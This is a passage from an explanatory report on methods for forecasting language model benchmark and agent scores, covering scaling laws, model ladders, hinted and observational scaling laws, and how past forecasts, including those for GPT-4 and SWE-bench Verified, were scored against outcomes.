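The formula fails on any problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The fit used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before training began.

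The published graph covers the third-easiest group, and GPT-4's point lies on the curve. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is a little surprising, since small models solve easy problems often enough to give good data. OpenAI gives no percentage error or baseline for any group. As with its loss forecast, outsiders have only the company's word for when the forecasts were made.

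The forecasts were also for the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the average pass rate people usually quote. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score was 67.0%, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5. The six forecasts did not predict that 67.0% score, because they were for average logarithms and left out the hardest problems.

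The same report discusses Hindsight Neglect, an entry in a contest for tasks that larger models do worse on. The model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was the right decision, given what the person knew at the time. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the trend would have given a forecast of a very low score. A forecast of no change would also have been wrong, but closer. OpenAI cites the task as an example of the capabilities that remain hard to predict. It also wrote that it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large runs began.

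### Model ladders

Another approach first predicts a model's loss on the benchmark's own answers, then uses that loss to predict its benchmark score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried this on two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion.

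They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. For every benchmark, they measured a task loss, which is the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The loss step of the forecast predicts this from the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

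*L*(*N*, *D*) = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *E*

The formula needs separate terms for model size and data because the two large models were trained on several hundred tokens per parameter, far more than would give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. A formula based on compute alone would give the same prediction for such a model and for a larger one trained on less text with the same compute.

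The accuracy step then converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Acc(*L*) = *a* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

At high loss, the curve stays near the score for random guessing. Bhagia and colleagues fitted it to about 1,400 points, collected by testing the ladder models repeatedly during training.

The whole ladder used less than 1% of the two large models' combined compute. Its largest run used about 1/80 of the 7B model's compute and 1/200 of the 13B model's. The errors below are percentages of each model's actual accuracy.

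| Benchmark | Error for the 7B model | Error for the 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 9.4% | 11.4% |
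| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Over all eight, they missed by an average of 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B. Some error is unavoidable on the smaller tests. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone.

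A two-step forecast can be accurate even when both steps are inaccurate, because their errors can partly cancel. This happened with BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions that Bhagia and colleagues left out of their main eight tasks because it was noisy. The predicted task loss was 11.4% off, and the step that predicts accuracy from loss was 4.3% off even when given the true loss. The combined forecast was only 1.8% off, but the errors can't be relied on to cancel for the next model.

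The choice of intermediate loss also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced the task loss with the ordinary loss on a collection of web text, the 7B error fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge but rose from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Switching losses would be useful if a developer could tell in advance which loss suits which benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues suggest using how much a small model's results vary near the end of its training as a warning sign. Across ten benchmarks, the variation in task loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy step for the 7B model. But most of that correlation comes from a single benchmark, Winogrande, which had both the largest variation and by far the largest error. When Winogrande is excluded from the published figures, the correlation drops to about 0.33.

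This was a backtest. Bhagia and colleagues don't describe registering a forecast before they had the results, and they tried several designs on the same two large models, so a developer using the best design on a new model should expect somewhat larger errors. They tested the ranked version of each benchmark, in which the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer option. In the other common version, the model reads all the options and names a letter. Models can't do this reliably until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of models that stops at 1.3 billion can't predict scores on that version.

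### Delphi's benchmark forecasts

Marin ran into a similar difficulty with Delphi, the series of models whose final loss it forecast to within 0.2%. As FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes it, Marin also forecast the largest model's results on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It used a two-step regression of the same general kind as the model ladders. But small Delphi models solve almost no GSM8K problems, so they contain very little information about how falling loss turns into rising accuracy. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, explain that Marin fitted the accuracy step to other developers' models instead. (Such methods are the subject of the next section.)

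Predicting accuracy from loss with a curve fitted to other developers' models can introduce errors, because those models trained on different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities, even when they differ in size, settings and architecture, provided they trained on the same data. At equal loss, a model trained on a lot of mathematics may solve many more word problems than one trained mostly on news and web pages, so a curve fitted to the first would overestimate the second's accuracy.

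The 0.2% error measures how well compute predicted pretraining loss, so it is little evidence of how accurate these three forecasts are. Predictions of accuracy from loss have to be scored separately. On GSM8K, the largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of problems, while Delphi models below 10²² FLOP had solved between 0.5% and 2%. A "no change" forecast from those smaller runs would have missed by about 24 points or more, so a method has much more room to improve on that kind of forecast for GSM8K than for loss.

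### Are these laws reliable?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had studied in 2024. Scores on 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

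Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by classifying the shapes of trends in existing data, not by fitting a law to small models and testing it on larger ones. The share of benchmarks that a developer could forecast well might be higher, because a scattered trend can still give a usable rough forecast, or lower, because a clean trend can bend just beyond the last data point.

Lourie and colleagues also found, perhaps more worryingly for forecasters, that comparisons between models trained on different data can depend on the text used to measure loss. The models have to be measured on a common text, and there is no obvious right choice. They compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two large text collections. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when the common text came from C4, but the C4 models looked much better at the same loss when it was computer code. On CoQA, a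 test of conversational question answering, changing the common text reversed the order of the two groups.

Whether scores follow a clean trend can also depend on how a study is set up. Lourie and colleagues could compare two studies with some of the same training data on ten tasks, and they show three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one study, whose models covered only a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

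Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reply with a test of extrapolation. Working at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and scored them on twelve benchmarks. They skip the intermediate loss and predict accuracy *Q* directly from compute:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ

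This looks much like OpenAI's HumanEval formula, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of many pass rates and Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of one average score. Their formula gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −log *Q*, a score of 0.8% rises to 9%, then 30%, 55%, 74% and 86%. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that random guessing counts as zero.

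The law holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which they set at 20 for the main test. Without this condition, two models could use the same compute in very different ways and get different scores. (They also offer a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens. It missed by 1.8 points on average on runs with more compute or a higher ratio than those in the fit.)

For the main test, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula, with a bend in the curve, fitted the small runs more closely but predicted the large ones slightly worse overall, as often happens with extra parameters. Its average error was 2.5 points, though it did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

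Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct law with two-step methods on their own models. The direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to compounding, since any error in the predicted loss feeds into the predicted accuracy.

That comparison doesn't settle which method is better for a very large run. The model ladders' forecasts were also off by about 4 points, but they reached 80 and 200 times beyond the largest small run, while Krajewski and colleagues went up to 6.7 times. And when Bhagia and colleagues used their own formula to predict accuracy in one step from size and data, they were off by more than 30 points on average. The direct law would need to be tested over a distance similar to the ladders'.

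The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues looked at a broad set of tasks, including many on which small models score close to chance. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and one training recipe, and they excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They say that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks, and that they have not tested mixture-of-experts models or the effects of post-training. So a developer can probably forecast a score that has already begun to rise, if the recipe stays fixed. Neither paper offers much help with forecasting a dangerous capability that no small model yet shows.

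GSM8K scores depend heavily on the training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues report a prediction error of 5.6 points, or 9.7% of the true score, which implies that their largest models solved very roughly 58% of the problems. The largest Delphi model had more than twice as much compute and solved 26%. Krajewski and colleagues took a tenth of their training text from a collection of worked mathematics, which probably explains a good part of the gap, although the two teams may also have run the test differently. When Krajewski's team trained models on C4 alone, scores on the code and maths benchmarks stayed at the level of chance. Their fit is still a backtest, because the same team trained all the models and then held the largest out of the fit.

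### Hints for small models

The most recent work addresses small models' scores of zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues make each benchmark easier by an adjustable amount until small models can solve some of it. They do this in three ways. Truncation gives the model the first part of a worked solution, with the final answer removed. Masking gives it the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out. Logit mixing adds a stronger "teacher" model's scores for each possible next token to the small model's scores.

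Each method has a hint level *H*, where *H* = 0 is the original benchmark. Hints have a large effect on scores. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model of 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP or more scores above 7% on GSM8K.

Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, and more hints have much the same effect as more compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues express this in one formula:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃))

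Here *C* is the logarithm of compute and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. *A* is the ceiling, *L* is the bottom of the S-curve, and *F* is the minimum accuracy. The formula uses a weighted sum of *C* and *H*, so a given increase in hints has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. A small model with strong hints therefore provides data on a part of the curve that only much larger models reach without hints. To forecast the large model's accuracy, the researchers entered its compute and set *H* to zero.

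With logit mixing, and using only Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. A standard law fitted to the same models' ordinary scores predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. When fitted to only the three smallest models, the standard law instead predicted too high a score, which suggests that the near-zero scores hardly constrain it.

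The 3-point result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice of cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the forecast with nine different sets of small models, and the average error was 3.3 points. The worst was 6.6, when the fit used models with no more than 0.03% of the target's compute. Randomness between training runs was a bigger problem. They had trained models with three seeds at every compute budget below 10²³, and when they used only the original seed for each budget, the average error rose to 10.2 points. A developer who wants forecasts this good has to repeat each small run several times with different seeds.

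They also applied truncation and masking to four families of finished models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3, using the number of parameters instead of compute. The benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, the median error was 21 points with the standard law and 4.3 with hints. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts was more accurate than the standard law on the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons.

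The 21 points are a weak baseline, however. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard law predicted almost 100% on AIME for a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points, compared with 88 for the standard law. But if the small models scored near zero, a forecast of "no change" would have missed by only about 12. The choice of cases also favoured hints, because van Adrichem and colleagues left out of the main results any pair of model family and benchmark in which every model already scored above zero, where the standard law should do better. The median error of a "no change" forecast would show more clearly how much skill hinting adds.

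Some of the accuracy comes from errors that offset each other. When the researchers extrapolated by more than a factor of ten on Delphi, masking alone predicted scores that were too low and truncation alone predicted scores that were too high, and the average of the two was closer. Logit mixing doesn't depend on such an offset, but it needs a good teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the small models. For the finished models, the researchers took the teacher from the same family, and the forecasts were poor. As the researchers applied them, all three methods also need a correct worked solution to every problem.

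These results are also backtests. The fit left out the larger models, but they already existed, and the researchers could see their scores while choosing the formula and the kinds of hint. Only Delphi is a proper series trained on one data recipe, and its largest size is one model trained with one seed. The method is easy to preregister because a developer needs only its small models and a set of worked solutions to record a forecast before the large run starts.

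## Benchmark scores predicted from models already published

Forecasting from a series of small models requires paying to train them. Marin avoided part of that cost for Delphi by using other developers' models for one step of its benchmark forecasts. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) train no models. They fit formulas, which they call observational scaling laws, to the public scores of existing models.

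A simple curve of score against compute predicts poorly across such a mixed collection of models. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, was trained with about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 31% on MMLU, while Qwen-14B scored 68% with a third less compute.

### How the method works

Ruan and colleagues first collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, mostly from public leaderboards. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer made in much the same way, such as the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

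They then reduce each model's eight scores to a few capability measures, which works because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum accounts for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three together for about 97%. The first roughly measures overall ability, the second gives more weight to maths and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

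Within a family *f*, each measure *S* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

*S* = *θ*_f log *C* + *ν*_f

For the first measure, this line explains more than 90% of the variation within a family. The last step is an S-shaped curve that turns the three measures into a score on the target task:

score = σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*)

Ruan and colleagues fit *α* and the *β*s to models from all families together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the curve to Finnveden (2020) and Owen (2024), who used it with scale in place of capability.

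Only *θ*_f and *ν*_f are specific to each family. The method therefore assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and that two models with the same three measures will get the same score on the target task, even if they come from different families.

An example with invented scores and a single capability measure shows the steps. Suppose the analysis of many families gives weights of 2/3 for a reading test, 2/3 for a common-sense test and 1/3 for a maths test. One family has three models, and its developer plans a fourth:

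| Training compute (FLOP) | Reading | Common sense | Maths | Capability *S* | Target task, from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 30% | 45% | 3% | 0.51 | 1% |
| 10²² | 42% | 60% | 12% | 0.72 | 6% |
| 10²³ | 54% | 72% | 27% | 0.93 | 33% |
| 10²⁴ (planned) | – | – | – | 1.14 | 80% |

For the smallest model, *S* is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.51. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.21, so the planned model should reach 1.14. If the curve fitted to all the families is σ(10*S* − 10), the forecast for the target task is 80%. The family's own models score no higher than 33%, so they provide little evidence of where the curve levels off, and that part of the curve comes from other families' models.

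### Forecasts that need the model to exist

Once a model exists, a forecaster can calculate *S* from its standard benchmark scores without using its training compute. Ruan and colleagues did this in their main tests, so they could include GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose developers have not published that figure. But the forecast is less ambitious, because it predicts a model's score on a new or expensive benchmark from standard scores that nobody has until the model has finished pretraining.

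A forecast made before training also requires a fitted line relating capability to compute within the model's family, and few families have enough models to fit one well. Ruan and colleagues extrapolated from compute within single families and found that doing so accurately usually takes at least five models. Even then, accuracy depended on the task. They tested Qwen1.5 on two tasks and OPT on two others, and the forecasts for each family were accurate on only one of its two tasks.

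The observational method also needs nearly complete scores. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of their table. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a public table in which 76.7% of the entries are missing, because developers choose which benchmarks to report. The paper filled the gaps to apply the observational method, and found that its own method, BenchPress, predicted scores more accurately. This is probably because BenchPress uses every score a model has, while the observational method uses only a fixed set of benchmarks.

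### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

For most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted the scores of the other 30. The largest of those, Llama 3 70B, used 75 times as much compute as that limit. The targets included four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of the usual one, because too many models below the usual limit already had nearly perfect scores.

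Ruan and colleagues found that forecasts based on the capability measures had a lower mean squared error on all four tasks than curves based on training compute or model size. When they moved the dividing line between weak and strong models, the capability measures had a much lower overall error in seven of eight set-ups. The forecasts were less accurate for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, perhaps because none of the eight standard benchmarks tests anything similar.

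These baselines are fairly easy to beat. BLOOM and Qwen-14B show that compute predicts benchmark scores poorly across model families. A harder baseline would assume that models rank the same on the target benchmark as they do on their average across the standard benchmarks.

The tests on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, use very few cases. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two agent benchmarks, so the test set was GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other. They report accurate predictions for both. When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

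A developer of a new benchmark can apply the method without testing many models. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave much the same curves as all 47, whereas 12 chosen at random did much worse.

### The formulas preregistered in May 2024

These tests are all backtests, so Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later on new models. By 1 September they had collected 20 of them from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B.

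They report that the formulas accurately predicted the new models' scores on the four emergent tasks. They also used formulas to forecast scores on GSM8K with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they call these forecasts reasonable. The forecasts without chain of thought were "a bit off" but still better than forecasts based on compute. The researchers had not said in advance how small an error would count as success.

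Preregistration like this is rare in the field, but it covers only the last step, in which the formulas convert scores on standard benchmarks into a score on the target task. The researchers put Llama 3.1's standard benchmark scores into the formulas after its release, so they didn't have to predict in May how capable it would be. Ruan and colleagues also report good forecasts on three harder benchmarks, but they fitted those formulas later, so these are further backtests.

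### The best score that a budget can buy

A developer planning a training run may care more about what a good team can achieve than about the average model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this as a boundary, the score that 98% of the post-trained models in their data do not exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They model the boundary as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute. The fit penalizes each model's distance from the curve, with a weight of 0.98 for models above it and 0.02 for models below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models.

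They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a single result can be an extreme outlier. One model with "Benchmaxx" in its name, built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 48% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The next best model built on the same base scored 8%.

Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next.

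| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Rose early, then fairly stable |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56.3% | Stable |

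On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models under the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is large relative to the 2% of models that should be above the boundary, since a 2-point miss means that either 4% of models are above it or none are.

Averaged over all tests, the S-shaped boundary had a penalty of 0.00493 on the next period's models. A single constant score for all amounts of compute had a penalty of 0.00623, so the boundary's skill score against it is 0.21. A persistence forecast, which copies a constant for each range of compute from the previous period, had a penalty of 0.00500, so the boundary's skill score against it is only 0.01. Even a perfect boundary has some penalty, so neither skill score could reach 1. The boundary therefore adds little within the range of compute that the earlier models already covered. It should be more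 useful for larger runs, but Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that both periods shared.

After adding newer models, up to March 2026, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose over the whole period from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A model of that size uses 10²⁴ FLOP if it trains on about 13 trillion tokens, so the table's 53.9% for MATH Level 5 was probably far too low for the latest models.

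Zhang and colleagues also repeated the principal component analysis on their own data. Three measures again explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute, whereas Ruan and colleagues found that all three generally did. The two teams used different models and benchmarks, so both may be right. The difference matters for tasks that depend on the second or third measure. In the preregistered formula for three-digit subtraction, the third measure has a weight of 39.6 and the first only 6.0. If the third doesn't rise with compute, a forecaster can't predict subtraction performance from a planned model's compute.

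### An outsider's forecasts for GPT-4

In February 2023 an outside forecaster published a set of predictions for GPT-4, and later scored them in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022 but did not release it until 14 March 2023. The forecaster therefore made the predictions after training had finished but without knowing the results, and the date of the predictions is public.

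The forecaster assumed that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 graphics processors for one to six months, which gave a median estimate of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 175 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens could plausibly have used roughly that much compute. The forecaster used a published scaling law to estimate this model's loss at 1.87, then predicted an MMLU score of about 79% from a straight line fitted to the estimated losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models.

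| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 79.4% | 86.4% | OpenAI |
| Training compute | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimate by Epoch AI, a research group |
| Loss | 1.87 | 1.85 | The forecaster's estimate from the MMLU score |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 300–500 billion | The forecaster's estimate |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 or 32,768, depending on the version | OpenAI |
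| Kind of input | Text | Text and images | OpenAI |
| How often people can tell its text from human writing | 50% (chance) | Unknown | – |

The close match on loss doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. OpenAI published no comparable loss, so the forecaster estimated one from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the same five models as the forecast. OpenAI did publish a loss on its internal code, about 1.2 bits per word, but a loss on code can't be used to test the forecast. The retrospective also converts that loss incorrectly, to 1.73 in the forecast's units instead of 0.83.

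This leaves MMLU as the main numerical test. The forecast was 7 points too low, which the forecaster describes as an error of 8.1%. A reader objected that it implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave, 20.6% of questions instead of 13.6%. The reader's measure is more useful near the top of the scale, where a few points can halve the number of mistakes. A natural baseline is the record at the time, 75.2%, which was 11.2 points too low. Against it, the forecast has a skill score of 0.38 on absolute error. (The original post now gives 78.9%, perhaps because its author corrected a table after a reader found a mistake in it. A forecaster who expects to be scored should keep a frozen copy.)

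Most of the miss may have come from the estimate of compute. Using Epoch AI's compute estimate in the same formulas, with parameters and tokens raised in proportion, changes the forecast to about 87%. Some of that agreement with the actual score must be luck, because the straight line missed two of the five models it was fitted to, GPT-3 and Gopher, by about 9 and 6 points.

Developers often keep training compute secret, so outsiders regularly have to estimate it. A wrong estimate can distort the forecast much more on a task where scores are rising steeply. In the invented example above, a forecaster who estimated the planned model's compute at a quarter of its true value would predict 53% instead of 80%.

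### Training on the test task

A model can also score well because of training on the test task, which means training on questions like those in a benchmark, though not necessarily the benchmark's own. According to Zhang and colleagues, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argued in 2024 that such training can make scores look more predictable than they are, and that it makes scores from different periods harder to compare, because developers do more of it in some periods than in others.

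Observational laws rely on correlations between benchmarks, so their forecasts can be wrong when a developer raises one score without improving the other abilities it usually tracks. GSM8K, a set of English maths problems, has the largest weight in the preregistered formula for predicting how well models answer questions in Persian. The two scores presumably correlate because models that were good at maths in 2024 were good at most things. If a developer raises a model's GSM8K score by 20 points through extra maths practice that does nothing for its Persian, a forecast of 50% on the Persian task becomes 64%. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for benchmark questions leaking into the training data.

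Zhang and colleagues looked for such leaks in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. They checked whether models released afterwards did better on it than their scores on MATH-500, an older test, would suggest. Across 90 models, they found a small advantage that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). This is some evidence against leaked AIME questions, but the comparison would miss the effect of general practice at competition maths, which would raise both scores.

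Setting the boundary at the 98th percentile gives some protection against a single model over-trained for the benchmark, but none if most developers train their models this way. One remedy is to give every model the same training for the benchmark before testing it. That would require training runs, which observational methods are meant to avoid, and outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model.

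### Post-training and longer reasoning

A formula based only on pretraining compute misses any gain from better post-training or from longer reasoning before the model answers. A forecast of pretraining loss has the same limitation.

This matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. The pattern is similar among frontier models. Scores on GPQA's hardest questions rose clearly with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and practice AIME papers showed no such trend.

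Forecasters can account for a technique they already know. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for GSM8K scores with and without chain-of-thought prompting, using only weaker models, and correctly predicted that the gain from it would grow as models became more capable. But they used basic prompting for most of their tests and left heavier use of test-time compute to future work.

Data from published models can't show the effect of a technique that nobody has used yet. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest refitting the boundary when too many new models score above it. A forecast can also include the release date, which assumes that techniques will keep improving at their past rate. Both methods rely on scores from recent models, so they can reflect a new technique only after the first models to use it have been released.

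## Agent performance predicted by extending trends over time

A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute a future model will use can still forecast from its likely release date. Release dates are public, and a later date also serves as a proxy for better techniques. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used this method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* to forecast agent performance about eleven months ahead. A program called a scaffold lets an agent's model run commands, read the results and continue until it finishes a task.

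### From a date to a score

The method first predicts general capability from the date, then a benchmark score from capability:

capability = *c* × date + *d*

score = σ(*e* × capability + *f*)

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of capability. One was the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, which observational scaling laws also use. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

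To predict the best available performance, they fitted the straight line only to frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model. They fitted the S-shaped curve σ to all the models. Substituting the first formula into the second gives an S-shaped curve in the release date, the same form used in a one-step forecast from the date. The extra step helps because weaker models can then be used to fit the curve that converts capability into a score.

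To choose a method, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Capability measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
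|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The researchers chose the method that used Elo ratings, although it came second, because nearly every frontier model had a public Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the other measure.

The backtest provides fairly weak support for that choice. Few models are on the frontier, so the differences in the table are noisy, and some test periods were only two months long. The comparison also lacks a baseline that predicts no change. All six benchmarks test question answering, whereas the real forecasts were for agents.

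### The forecasts for January 2026

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and an agent solves one if its code changes pass a set of tests. Cybench consists of cybersecurity exercises. RE-Bench tests agents on machine-learning research, and a score of 1 represents the level that human experts reached.

An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold that offered two command shells and a file editor, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a "low-elicitation" forecast for simple scaffolds and a "high-elicitation" forecast for the best ones.

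The paper forecasts scores of 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, but its introduction gives 55% and 85%, so strict scoring requires choosing which figures to use. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 at its release in November 2025. The nearest match for simple set-ups is the benchmark team's minimal agent, which gives the model only a command shell and scored about 74% with Claude Opus 4.5.

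| SWE-bench Verified | "No change" (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Skill score on absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple set-up | 33% | 54% | about 74% | −20 points | 0.5 |
| Best set-up | 62% | 87% | 81% | +6 points | 0.7 |

Both forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, but the one for the simple set-up was too low and the one for the best set-up was too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they took no account of models that reason at length before answering. They expected the gap between the two set-ups to grow from 29 points to 33, but it shrank to about 7. Developers had probably trained the newer models to work as agents, so an elaborate scaffold improved their scores less. The simple set-ups also differ somewhat, because Pimpale and colleagues stopped every run after 50 messages, which might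 have lowered a later model's score by a few points.

The Cybench forecasts were 55% and 66%. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the problems within ten attempts, above both forecasts. But an agent that solves a problem on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so a ten-attempt score can be much higher than a single-attempt score. The forecasts were probably too low, but we can't tell from this result by how much.

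The forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 0.73. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit that built the benchmark, now mostly combines RE-Bench with other tasks in a single measure that can't be compared with the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues also gave a 95% interval for when agents would reach a score of 1, but it runs from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would fit it.

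### Faulty tasks

The 6-point error for the best set-ups may be due as much to the benchmark as to the forecast. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so a forecast of 87% could not have come true.

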